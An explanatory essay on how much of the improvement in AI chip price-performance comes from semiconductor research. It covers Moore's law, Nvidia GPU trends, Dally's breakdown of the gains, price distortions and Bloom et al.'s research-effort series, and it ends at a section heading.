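# How much computing hardware improvement comes from semiconductor research, and what this means for compute forecasts

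## Chips, compute and the question of attribution

Semiconductor research develops ways to design and manufacture computer chips that calculate faster, use less power or cost less. Engineers have pursued it since they invented the integrated circuit around 1960, and the price of computing has fallen for most of that time. AI developers depend on falling prices more than most buyers do. Chips and time on them account for 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

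AI forecasts depend on how cheap computing will become. Some forecasters extend the past trend. Others tie the trend to research and ask how much faster prices would fall if the chip industry spent more on it, or if AI systems did part of the work. The second approach requires an estimate of how much past improvement the industry's own research caused. Lens makers, software engineers and publicly funded physicists also contributed, so a forecaster who credits everything to the chip industry will expect too much from a larger chip research budget.

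### Transistors, nodes and Moore's law

A chip is a set of electronic circuits on one small piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon. Its basic component is the transistor, a switch whose on and off states represent the 1s and 0s of digital arithmetic. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in a laptop, does calculations largely in sequence, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does many at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but GPUs also suit training neural networks, which likewise consists mostly of identical, independent calculations. *AI Chips*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that AI chips are tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs.

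Manufacturers use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, a process called photolithography. A process node is a generation of this printing equipment and the materials it needs. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, describes the traditional step from one node to the next as a 30 percent cut in the smallest dimension that a factory can reliably print. This roughly halves the area of each transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so about twice as many fit on the same silicon. Manufacturers once named nodes after that smallest dimension, so the smallest feature on a 130-nanometre chip was 130 nanometres across. The names have kept getting smaller, but Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) describes the current ones as marketing labels that correspond to no physical distance, so nobody can infer a chip's cost or energy use from its node's name.

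Moore's law describes growth in the number of components on a chip. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, started from a trade-off. Adding components to a circuit spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but eventually defects ruin so many circuits that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore observed that this lowest-cost number had been doubling roughly every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. The doubling refers to this count, though he also forecast that the cost per component would fall by 1970 to a tenth of its 1965 level. The projection did not depend on smaller transistors, since he calculated that 65,000 components would fit on a quarter of a square inch with the tolerances then in use. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital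 Integrated Electronics*, expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Getting from a count to a price takes a further step, which Flamm writes as an identity:

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit of silicon area × silicon area per transistor

If the area per transistor halves every three years and the processing cost stays flat, the cost per transistor falls by 21 percent a year, but if the processing cost doubles over the same period, the cost per transistor doesn't change. A chart from the chip designer Qualcomm, reproduced by Stanford University, shows the cost per transistor starting to level off around 2012, although engineers kept packing circuits more densely. Processor clock rates had already stalled around 2003 and 2004 because chips could not shed the extra heat, while transistor counts kept rising with new nodes every two years.

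### FLOP/s and FLOP per dollar

The usual measure of a chip's arithmetic speed is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (such as additions or multiplications) it can do each second. FLOP without the "/s" is an amount of arithmetic. An AI model's training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train it.

FLOP per dollar, or price-performance, is the amount of arithmetic that a dollar of hardware buys. A hypothetical chip that does 10^15 FLOP/s, costs $30,000 and lasts two years (about 63 million seconds) would do 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it ran without pause, or roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Analysts often leave out the lifetime and report FLOP/s per dollar. Both measures grow at the same rate if every chip is assumed to have the same lifetime.

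A chip's speed can improve much more than its price-performance. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), and the H100 did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Since it also cost about six times as much, it was about a hundred times as fast. Comparing only FLOP/s would therefore overstate the gain in computation per dollar by a factor of six.

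Even the seventeenfold figure may partly reflect lower-precision arithmetic. A chip can do more operations per second if each number has fewer bits, and as a rough rule halving the bits doubles the throughput. Epoch AI's overview doesn't name the number format for either side of the ratio. Price is also a complication because it includes the seller's profit. If strong demand lets Nvidia charge more for the same chip, FLOP per dollar falls.

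### Who does the research

Making an AI chip involves several companies. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei design the chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that builds other firms' designs, manufactures nearly all of them, though Huawei has used a separate supply chain since US export controls restricted its access. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component. TSMC and the memory makers buy their machines from specialist equipment firms. One of these, ASML in the Netherlands, is the only producer of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features. CSET notes that US firms dominate chip-design software.

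An improvement made by one of these firms often shows up in another's product. For example, when ASML builds a machine that prints finer lines, the extra FLOP per dollar appears in Nvidia's chips. The relevant knowledge also extends well beyond circuits. Flamm lists materials, optical systems, ultraclean manufacturing, factory automation, circuit design and simulation, and the software for modelling all of these. The firms also draw on research by universities and government laboratories, and the firms' own accounts omit most of its cost.

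Coordination mattered as well as research effort. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, a US research consortium, sponsored a roadmap meant to bring new manufacturing technology to market sooner. The lithography, materials and tools for a new node had to be ready at the same time. The interval between nodes shortened from about three years to two, and Flamm judges that the planning "apparently succeeded" in raising the tempo for more than a decade. If he is right, research spending explains only part of the faster pace. The industry also used its own products in research, and cheaper computers cut the cost of modelling and designing the next chips.

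### The compute identity and growth rates

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), sets out the accounting behind this kind of forecast. The compute in a training run is the money spent on it times what each dollar buys:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

When two quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add:

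growth of training compute = growth of spending + growth of FLOP per dollar

Davidson also multiplies by the efficiency of training algorithms and calls the result effective compute. Better algorithms get more out of each FLOP but do not change how many FLOP a dollar buys, so they do not count toward any estimate of what hardware research achieved.

The sum is exact only for continuous rates. A quantity with a continuous growth rate g grows by a factor of e^g each year and doubles every 0.693/g years. The full *Takeoff speeds report* uses a rate of 28 percent for GPUs. At that rate, FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of e^0.28, or 1.32, each year and doubles every 0.693/0.28 = 2.5 years. This matches the doubling time of 2.46 years in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*. Treating the 28 percent as an ordinary yearly increase would give a doubling time of 2.8 years and a twelvefold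 gain over a decade, instead of the sixteenfold gain from the continuous rate.

How much hardware improvement matters to a compute forecast depends on how fast spending grows. Davidson guesses that spending on the largest training run will grow at about 97 percent a year once companies and governments recognise the economic potential of advanced AI. He expects this to fall to about 22 percent once a single run uses as large a share of the world's chips as it practically can. If hardware improves at 28 percent a year, it accounts for a little over a fifth of the growth in training compute in the first phase and more than half in the second.

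### One trend, two histories

A record of chip prices and speeds can't show how much of the improvement came from the chip industry's own research. If FLOP per dollar grew 28 percent a year, the record would look the same whether that research caused all of the growth or only half, with advances in other fields causing the rest.

Suppose annual chip research suddenly doubles, its contribution doubles too, and the other fields continue as before. The table shows the growth of FLOP per dollar immediately after the change, with the doubling time in brackets. The last row shows the growth if chip research stops instead.

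| Chip research | Chip research caused all past growth | Other fields caused half |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 28% (2.5 years) | 28% (2.5 years) |
| Doubles | 56% (1.2 years) | 42% (1.7 years) |
| Stops | 0% (never) | 14% (5 years) |

If the higher rates lasted ten years, the gap between 56 and 42 percent would compound to a fourfold difference in computing per dollar. The higher rates probably would not last, although the two histories would still diverge. Models of this kind relate FLOP per dollar to cumulative research, meaning all the research done so far, and a doubled budget is a large addition to that total only at first.

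The top row shows why some forecasters could ignore attribution. Bio Anchors, an earlier framework that estimates the compute needed for advanced AI partly from comparisons with the brain, extended the price trend, with FLOP per dollar doubling every 2.5 years. That requires no view on what caused the trend, as long as all the causes persist. Davidson's forecast belongs in the middle row because he wanted to know what would happen if research budgets grew faster and AI systems took over some of the research. As a simplification, described in a footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report*, he assumed that all increases in FLOP per dollar are due to hardware research. His estimate of about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research depends on that assumption.

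### What the gain consists of, who produced it, and what would have happened otherwise

Asking where the improvement in computing hardware came from can mean asking how much each engineering change contributed, whose research produced the improvement, or what would have happened with more or less research. Each question needs different evidence, and it is easy to present an answer to one as an answer to another.

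Moore's 1975 lecture gives an early engineering breakdown of the growth in components on the most complex chips, which rose about 65,000-fold between 1959 and 1975. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer circuits and devices that wasted less of the surface. Counted in doublings, the shares are about 4.3, 5 and 6.6 out of 16. The largest share is a remainder, so it includes any error in the other two. The breakdown was still useful for forecasting. Moore judged that cleverer design could add perhaps one more factor of four, so he expected the doubling to slow down. Epoch AI reasons in the same way about number formats, which have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little room left to shrink. But a breakdown like Moore's does not identify who did the work, because the factor for finer lines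 would be 32 whether they came from Intel's engineers, a lens maker or a university group.

How much hardware improvement is credited to semiconductor research depends partly on how broadly one defines the industry, because a broader definition counts some outside contributions as the industry's own. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson counts about $80 billion of semiconductor research for 2022, and mentions that research on computing and electronics as a whole comes to around $400 billion. The argument for the wider figure is that chips rely on those neighbouring fields in the long run. He thinks a figure narrower than $80 billion, for research on AI chips alone, is probably more relevant over a few years, while designers adapt existing nodes to AI.

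Asking what would have happened without a given contribution is harder, because the resulting shares need not add up to 100 percent. A new node needs lithography, materials and design tools. If any one of them were missing, the node would not arrive, so each is responsible, in this sense, for the whole gain. When two firms race to build the same machine, neither makes much difference alone, because if one dropped out, the other would deliver the machine a little later. Some gains need little research of any kind. Moore wrote in 1965 that manufacturers could raise the share of working circuits through engineering effort alone, without fundamental research.

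To estimate the effect of extra chip research, a forecaster needs to know how much hardware would improve without it. The historical record shows only that research and FLOP per dollar have risen together. A growing computer market could cause both by paying for larger laboratories and for factories that are larger and cheaper to run, even if the laboratories contributed little to the improvement in FLOP per dollar.

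## How fast hardware has improved and what the gains consist of

Any estimate of what chip research has achieved depends on which measure of speed it uses, because a single chip has several official speeds. Nvidia's H100 does about one quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and two quadrillion on 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit figure rises to four quadrillion if half of the numbers in the AI model are zeros, which the chip can skip. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a conference talk by Nvidia's chief scientist (Dally 2023), lists all of these speeds. A trend line that started at the lowest of them and ended at the highest would show a fourfold improvement even if the chip were the same.

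### Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, 2007 to 2025

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, reduce this problem by tracking each number format separately. Their dataset covers all 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for datacenters from the mid-2000s through 2025 and leaves out the company's gaming and workstation cards. For speed they used theoretical peaks, mostly from Nvidia's own documents, because no benchmark covers the whole period. They then fitted an exponential curve to each measure:

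speed = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year, α sets the starting level and β is the continuous growth rate. For 16-bit speed, β is about 0.48, so speed grows 62 percent a year and doubles every 1.43 years.

| Measure | Yearly growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 |
| 64-bit speed, chips with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.05 |
| 64-bit speed, chips with few 64-bit units | 20% | 3.79 |
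| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 |
| Release price | 15% | 5.03 |
| Power consumption | 5% | about 15 |

The figures in the top two rows are due in large part to specialised matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores and introduced in 2017. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In one cycle, a first-generation Tensor Core could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Neural network computation consists mostly of matrix products, so AI developers can use nearly all of this extra speed. Tensor Cores and the hardware for 16-bit numbers introduced a year earlier together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

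Even these rows do not hold the number format entirely fixed. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues enter their 32-bit speed in the 16-bit series. That was the best developers could do at the time, but it means the trend includes one halving of the format. From 2020 the 32-bit series relies on a format called TF32, which Epoch AI lists as 19-bit. Only the 64-bit rows keep the same format throughout, and they probably understate what engineers could have achieved, because Nvidia gave the space on the chip to other formats. Its B300 of 2025 has so few 64-bit units that it falls into the slower group. For a fixed format that designers were trying to speed up, the rate is probably between 40 and 62 percent.

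Changes were steeper among the fastest chips of each year. In that smaller sample, 16-bit speed grew 69 percent a year, slightly slower than Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when smaller transistors still brought higher clock rates. This time, though, price rose by 23 percent a year and power by 9 percent. Nvidia's C870 of 2007 drew 171 watts, and the B300 draws 1,100. Part of the speed gain therefore came from building bigger and hotter machines, which does little to increase the computation a dollar buys.

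16-bit speed has outgrown memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from the memory beside it, by about 32 percent a year. Fetching data can also take far more energy than computing with it. In estimates that Dally shows, reading one 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, while multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7. A chip whose arithmetic units wait for data does not reach its peak speed, so a trend in peak speeds overstates the gain for any workload that depends heavily on memory.

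Better software, by contrast, can speed up training without raising a chip's peak FLOP/s. On MLPerf, a standard set of AI training benchmarks, Nvidia reported that software improvements alone made A100 chips up to 2.5 times faster over about two and a half years. The chip's owner benefits from such a speedup as much as from one that comes from new hardware.

### Why published rates differ

Epoch AI found that 16-bit speed grew by only 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. The two studies draw partly on the same specifications but sample and sort them differently. Epoch AI's data cover some 170 devices from several manufacturers, and a rarely used chip counts as much as a popular one. Epoch AI also puts the speeds of ordinary cores and matrix units into separate series, so neither series includes the gain from switching to matrix units, which was the biggest single improvement developers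 got in the period.

Del Sozzo and colleagues put both kinds of core into one series because they compete for the same space on the chip. This seems right for a history of what buyers received, but the combined series is a weaker guide to the next decade because Nvidia's introduction of matrix units was a one-time gain.

The fastest published rate is known as Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but the rate varies by source. The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of computing, quotes a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* column as saying that AI chips "more than double in performance every two years". Epoch AI lists the law with a doubling time of 1.08 years. In its 2024 version, Nvidia claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138 percent a year. That is a doubling every 0.8 years, and more than twice the growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for 16-bit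 speed.

That last version runs from the P100 of 2016, which performs 19 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, to the B200 of 2024, which performs 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers when it skips zeros. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, and skipping zeros for a factor of two. Without these two changes, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84 percent a year. Much of the remaining gap to 62 percent probably comes from the starting point. The P100 was Nvidia's last flagship before Tensor Cores, and its successor is about six times as fast on Dally's chart. Starting just before that jump makes the trend look steep, particularly because it is based on five chips.

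### Computation per dollar and per watt

Speed grew faster than price, so FLOP per dollar rose too. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the increase at 31 percent a year for 32-bit arithmetic (doubling every 2.5 years) and 41 percent for 16-bit (2.0 years), or 50 percent for models that let the chip skip zeros (1.7 years). The 32-bit rate is almost the same as the one Davidson used in the *Takeoff speeds report*, so his figure still describes 32-bit arithmetic well but looks low for the formats that AI developers now use. Memory bandwidth per dollar improved by only 8 percent a year, doubling every nine years.

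These per-dollar rates are less certain than the speeds. Nvidia seldom publishes a retail price for its datacenter chips, and large customers negotiate their own terms. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of their GPUs for lack of a release price. They also didn't adjust prices for inflation, and doing so would raise the per-dollar rates somewhat.

Epoch AI's newest series starts from purchases instead of product launches. For each quarter since 2023 it divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold by the money spent on them:

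performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Chips that sell in large numbers count for more than chips that few people buy. Performance means operations per second times the number of bits in each operand, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. This removes most of the gain from lower-precision number formats. Even so, the fitted trend is growth of 49 percent a year in constant dollars (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), a doubling time of 1.7 years.

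The series covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Measured from the first quarter to the last, growth was about 40 percent a year, not 49. But a longer comparison in the same source supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, a gain of 49 percent a year over nine years.

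Nvidia's computation per watt has grown faster than its computation per dollar, because power rose more slowly than price. For Nvidia's fastest chips, computation per watt in 16-bit arithmetic grew 55 percent a year. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* found a slower rate for leading chips from all manufacturers. A chip's owner pays for both the hardware and the electricity, so if computation per watt keeps growing faster than computation per dollar, the purchase price will make up a growing share of the total cost.

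### A thousandfold gain, factor by factor

In a 2023 talk, Dally broke down a thousandfold gain in the speed of Nvidia's chips over ten years. He measured speed at inference, which means running a trained AI model, and allowed the number format to change between chips. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), a set of slides for a workshop on datacenter electricity, extends the breakdown to a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years. Because the factors multiply, the last column of the table gives each one in doublings, as the previous section did for Moore's 1975 breakdown.

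| Source of the gain | Ten years, to the H100 | Twelve years, to the B200 | Share of all doublings, to the B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser number formats | 16× | 32× | 41% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 2× | 8% |
| Larger dies | – | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× | |

The figures are rounded estimates, and the slides do not show how Dally derived them, but they give a good idea of the proportions. Manufacturing, the part that Moore's law describes, contributed about an eighth of the doublings. Its factor of three in twelve years amounts to one doubling every seven and a half years. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's website, likewise attributes a factor of only 2.5 of the first thousandfold gain to the whole move from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre nodes.

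Smaller number formats contributed most. To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every digit of one with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Dally estimates that, in an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules and 7,700 square micrometres of silicon, whereas multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 picojoules and 282 square micrometres. Designers can therefore fit many more of the smaller multipliers on the same chip. Smaller formats cause larger rounding errors, which AI developers accept because neural networks tolerate them well, but an engineer simulating a bridge might not accept them.

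Dally's factor of 16 is the square of the fourfold reduction in width from 32 bits to 8. Under the rough rule that halving the bits doubles the speed, which Del Sozzo and colleagues also use, the same change would account for only a factor of four, and the remaining factor of four would come from the matrix units or something else. The division of the gain between number formats and specialised circuits is therefore partly a matter of convention. Under either rule, little further gain is available from shorter numbers, because the B200 already works with 4-bit numbers and two more halvings would leave a single bit.

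Better formats with the same number of bits can still help. Dally describes 4-bit numbers on a logarithmic scale, with steps that widen as the values grow. Their worst rounding error is 9 percent, compared with 33 percent for ordinary 4-bit integers. A logarithmic format also turns multiplication into addition, which needs a much smaller circuit, although additions then become harder. Such improvements would make 4-bit arithmetic useful for more purposes, but they probably would not bring another factor of 32.

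The second-largest factor was complex instructions, which do more work per instruction. Before a chip can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. In Dally's estimates, this overhead takes twenty times as much energy as the arithmetic when each instruction orders a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. When one instruction orders a whole matrix product, the overhead falls to 16 percent of the arithmetic's energy. Designers have nearly exhausted this source, since removing the remaining overhead completely would cut the energy per operation by only another 14 percent.

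Sparsity takes advantage of the many parameters in a neural network that hardly affect its output. Developers set at least two in every group of four to zero, and the chip skips the multiplications by those zeros. This doubles the peak speed, but only for models prepared this way, so Del Sozzo and colleagues report it separately. Dally sees room for chips that exploit a higher share of zeros. Keeping one parameter in four instead of two could in principle double the speed again, provided the model stays accurate.

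Gains from larger dies are easier to repeat but less valuable. A die is the single piece of silicon that carries a circuit, and the area a lithography machine can expose at once limits its size. The B200 gets around this limit by joining two dies of the maximum size so that they work as one chip, and its manufacturer can go on to join four or eight. Two dies double the product's FLOP/s, but they use twice the silicon and cost about twice as much to make, so FLOP per dollar stays roughly the same.

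The table has no row for power, although power also rose. Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency over the same twelve years at 1,250-fold. Speed is efficiency times power, so a 5,000-fold gain in speed means that each chip also draws about four times as much power. Clock speed has no row either, but any increase is presumably part of the process factor. Nvidia's official peak speeds already assume a boosted clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot.

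In the last step in Dally's table, from the H100 to the B200, speed rose about fivefold. Halving the number of bits per number, from eight to four, contributed a factor of 2, doubling the silicon area another 2, and the improved manufacturing process 1.2. None of the gain came from better instructions or more sparsity. By this account, a buyer who needs 8-bit arithmetic and pays for silicon by the square millimetre would have gained only the factor of 1.2 from the process.

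Dally expects roughly another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, but gives no date. At the past pace of 1,250-fold in twelve years, a tenfold gain would take about four years. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue at the same rates, because much of the progress came from measures such as coarser number formats and multiple dies, which may soon yield less. Dally and Del Sozzo's group both expect further improvement, but neither names a new source as large as the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers.

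### Manufacturing and design

Dally's table separates the manufacturing process from chip designers' choices. This matters for attribution because foundries and their suppliers develop the processes, while chip designers develop the instructions and the matrix units. But the table presents the gains as separate factors to be multiplied, which doesn't show that the two kinds of progress depend on each other. For example, matrix units take up space that a coarser process might not have provided at an acceptable price.

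One way to separate gains in manufacturing from gains in design is to estimate how fast an old design would run if a modern factory made it. *CPU DB*, an open database of microprocessors that Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues published in 2012, contains the data for such comparisons. It starts with the Intel 4004 of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors, a clock rate of up to 740 kilohertz and a speed of 60,000 instructions a second. Danowitz and colleagues calculate the clock rate that an old design's circuits could reach with the faster transistors of a newer process. If a real chip made with that process is faster than the old design would be, the difference is due to design.

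The clock rate alone is not enough, because main memory has sped up far less than processors. A processor with twice the clock rate would spend a larger share of its time waiting for data. The database's comparison therefore also uses a larger cache, a small store of data on the chip, sized to keep that share the same as before. As a rule of thumb, a cache has to be four times as large to halve the number of times the processor must go to main memory. A design that ran twice as fast would therefore need about four times the cache. The newer process has to supply the transistors for it, so a comparison meant to isolate the effect of faster transistors also includes the effect of having more of them.

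Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), applied similar reasoning to accelerators, chips specialised for one kind of task. A post for SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, explains the split. One part of an accelerator's gain comes from having more, faster or more efficient transistors. The rest, which they call the chip specialisation return, measures how well the designers used the transistors they had:

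gain = gain from better transistors × chip specialisation return

They estimated both parts from more than 1,000 chip data sheets, according to BINUS University's repost of a news article about the work. They concluded that the returns to specialisation should also shrink once the number of transistors stops growing, and sooner than most engineers expected. Much of the benefit of specialisation comes from finding a better arrangement for a given number of transistors, and there are only so many good arrangements.

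Later chips do not clearly refute Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument. On Dally's chart, Nvidia's flagship became 16 times as fast between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024, but a factor of two came from halving the width of the number format again and another from using twice the silicon. Fuchs and Wentzlaff would not count the extra silicon as a gain from design, since their measure assumes a fixed physical budget. The remaining factor of four includes gains from two improvements in the manufacturing process. The overhead figures also fit their argument, because once 86 percent of an instruction's energy goes to arithmetic, better instructions can save little more.

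Estimates of research returns now depend heavily on which output is measured. Twelve years of research brought 1.6 doublings in the process factor alone, but more than 12 in the speed of AI inference with every change of format included. Both numbers describe real progress, and a forecaster who divides either one by research spending has to say which technology the spending was for.

### Why a price is not a cost

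FLOP per dollar can change when a chip's price changes, even if the chip itself does not. For example, Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, the chip's performance per dollar rose 25 percent, though its specifications stayed the same. An analyst who divided that gain by research spending would wrongly attribute the effect of a lower price to engineering.

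The seller's margin also differs between chips. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and pays manufacturing partners to produce them. Epoch AI therefore values TPUs at what Google pays, but values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay Nvidia. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Some of that advantage reflects Nvidia's profit and some may come from engineering, but the data do not show how much comes from each. If Nvidia halved its prices, performance per dollar on its chips would double, a gain that takes 1.7 years at the recent trend.

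Changes in sellers' margins can make FLOP per dollar understate hardware progress as well as overstate it. Suppose a new chip is three times as fast as its predecessor and costs the same to make, but strong demand lets the seller charge 50 percent more. FLOP per dollar then doubles at the price buyers pay, but triples when measured against production cost. Something similar may have happened with AI chips since 2023, when demand rose sharply. If so, FLOP per dollar understates what research achieved over those years.

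Export rules have had a smaller effect of the same kind. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed mainly for export to China under US restrictions, and it offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. In the third quarter of 2024, it accounted for about a tenth of the spending in Epoch AI's data. If that money had bought H100s instead, average performance per dollar would have been about 6 percent higher. Research caused neither the lower average nor the recovery after H20 sales collapsed in 2025.

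In Qualcomm's chart, mentioned earlier, the cost per transistor starts to level off around 2012, when Dally's account begins. If the chart is right, transistors became little cheaper while AI chips became thousands of times faster, and most of the gain in FLOP per dollar came from getting more operations out of each transistor. Manufacturing would then have contributed even less to FLOP per dollar than the factor of three it contributed to speed.

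Shortages temporarily raise hardware costs. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that demand from AI datacenters has caused a shortage of memory chips and raised their prices. Suppose memory makes up 40 percent of a chip's price, the price of memory doubles, and the seller passes the increase on. The chip would then cost 40 percent more and FLOP per dollar would fall by 29 percent, which would cancel about ten months of progress at Epoch AI's rate. Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025, so it would not show such an increase in 2026.

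Government statisticians account for changes in a product's quality with a quality-adjusted price, which estimates what a fixed level of performance would cost each year. If a new processor sells for the same price as the old one and does twice as much, its quality-adjusted price has halved. This price already reflects the improvement in performance, so a forecaster who adds the improvement again counts it twice. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Intel's processor prices fell by 42 percent a year from 2004 to 2013 while performance rose by 29 percent a year, and that both trends increased performance per dollar.

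The 42 percent figure is probably quality-adjusted and already includes the faster chips. In that case, performance per dollar grew about 1.7-fold a year, or 135-fold over nine years. If the two trends were separate, it would have grown 2.2-fold a year, or more than a thousandfold over the same period, which is hard to believe of ordinary processors in a decade when clock rates had stalled. The interpretation of the price index therefore changes the estimate by about a factor of ten.

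Over a decade or more, most of these distortions are small next to the underlying trend. Margins can double once or twice, while FLOP per dollar doubled four or five times in the decade to 2025. Over two or three years, however, the distortions can be larger than the trend. A trend fitted to Epoch AI's data in mid-2024 would have shown that progress had almost stopped, while a trend starting at that point would have shown a doubling every year. The change came from buyers waiting for a new generation of chips and then switching to it, not from semiconductor research stopping and then accelerating.

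## How semiconductor research is counted

To compare hardware progress with research, an analyst needs a record of research effort over several decades. Chip companies report their total research spending every year, but not how much of it went into making transistors smaller. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) built the best-known record from company accounts and patents. They concluded that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

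"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests an assumption in many models of economic growth, that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate. It therefore counts research in people instead of dollars, and measures progress by the number of transistors on a chip, the original form of Moore's law, instead of by speed or price. It was not designed to measure how much of Moore's law the industry's own research caused.

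### Company accounts and patent shares

*Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) starts with the research spending of more than 35 multinational companies, taken mostly from Compustat, a database of company accounts. In a few cases, such as Siemens and Samsung, it adds figures from annual reports.

The list of firms whose research is counted has to include those that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. An early draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) put Intel's share of semiconductor research in 1971 at 2.7 percent. A series that counted only the later leaders would therefore start close to zero and greatly exaggerate the growth. In that draft, Intel's research alone rose 1,265-fold between 1971 and 2014.

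Conglomerates such as AT&T, IBM and Toshiba are harder to handle because much of their research had nothing to do with chips. For these firms, Bloom and colleagues look up the share of patents that fall in class H01L, the patent offices' category for semiconductors. They smooth this share over time and multiply:

semiconductor research = total research spending × share of patents in semiconductors

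A hypothetical conglomerate that spends $2 billion on research and has 15 percent of its patents in H01L would add $300 million to the total. The method assumes that a semiconductor patent takes as much research as a patent in the firm's other fields.

The "broad" series applies the patent share only to conglomerates and counts all research at specialised firms like Intel. The "narrow" series applies it to every firm. The difference is large because much of a chip company's work on processor design and software probably falls into other patent classes. The narrow series therefore better matches progress in transistor density, while the broad series better matches progress in FLOP per dollar, which also depends on design.

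Bloom and colleagues also include equipment makers' research in some versions of the calculation and leave it out of others. If chipmakers paid the full value of every better machine, the benefit would count as progress in the equipment industry, and the research should be counted there too. But if a machine is worth more than its price, part of the equipment maker's progress shows up in chipmaking. For transistor density, the case for including equipment makers seems strong, since their machines print the transistors.

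### From dollars to effective researchers

Next, Bloom and colleagues divide each year's spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree:

effective researchers = research spending / average graduate income

The blogger behind Nintil redid the calculation with the same data but kept only TSMC and the companies that supply chip factories. In his figures, their research spending rose from $81 million in 1995 to $1,263 million in 2015, while graduate income rose from $48,450 to $92,898. Dividing spending by income gives about 1,700 effective researchers in 1995 and 13,600 in 2015. Spending therefore grew almost 16-fold, while effective researchers grew about eightfold. These researcher numbers are not headcounts, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials.

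Wages usually rise faster than consumer prices as an economy grows, so a laboratory that kept the same staff for forty years would spend more each year even after inflation. If an analyst adjusted its budget only for inflation, its research would seem less productive each year, although the same people were producing the same results. Dividing research spending by wages avoids this problem. It also gives less weight to less able researchers, if they earn less.

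Average graduate income is an imperfect measure, though, because the average graduate may become less exceptional as more people go to college. Pay for equally able people would then have risen faster than the average. To test this, Bloom and colleagues assume wages grow one percentage point faster each year, which lowers the growth of effective researchers by the same amount. The blogger behind Nintil also questions using American wages for firms in Taiwan and Europe. If research moved to places where engineers cost less, the number of researchers grew faster than the series shows.

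### An 18-fold rise in research effort

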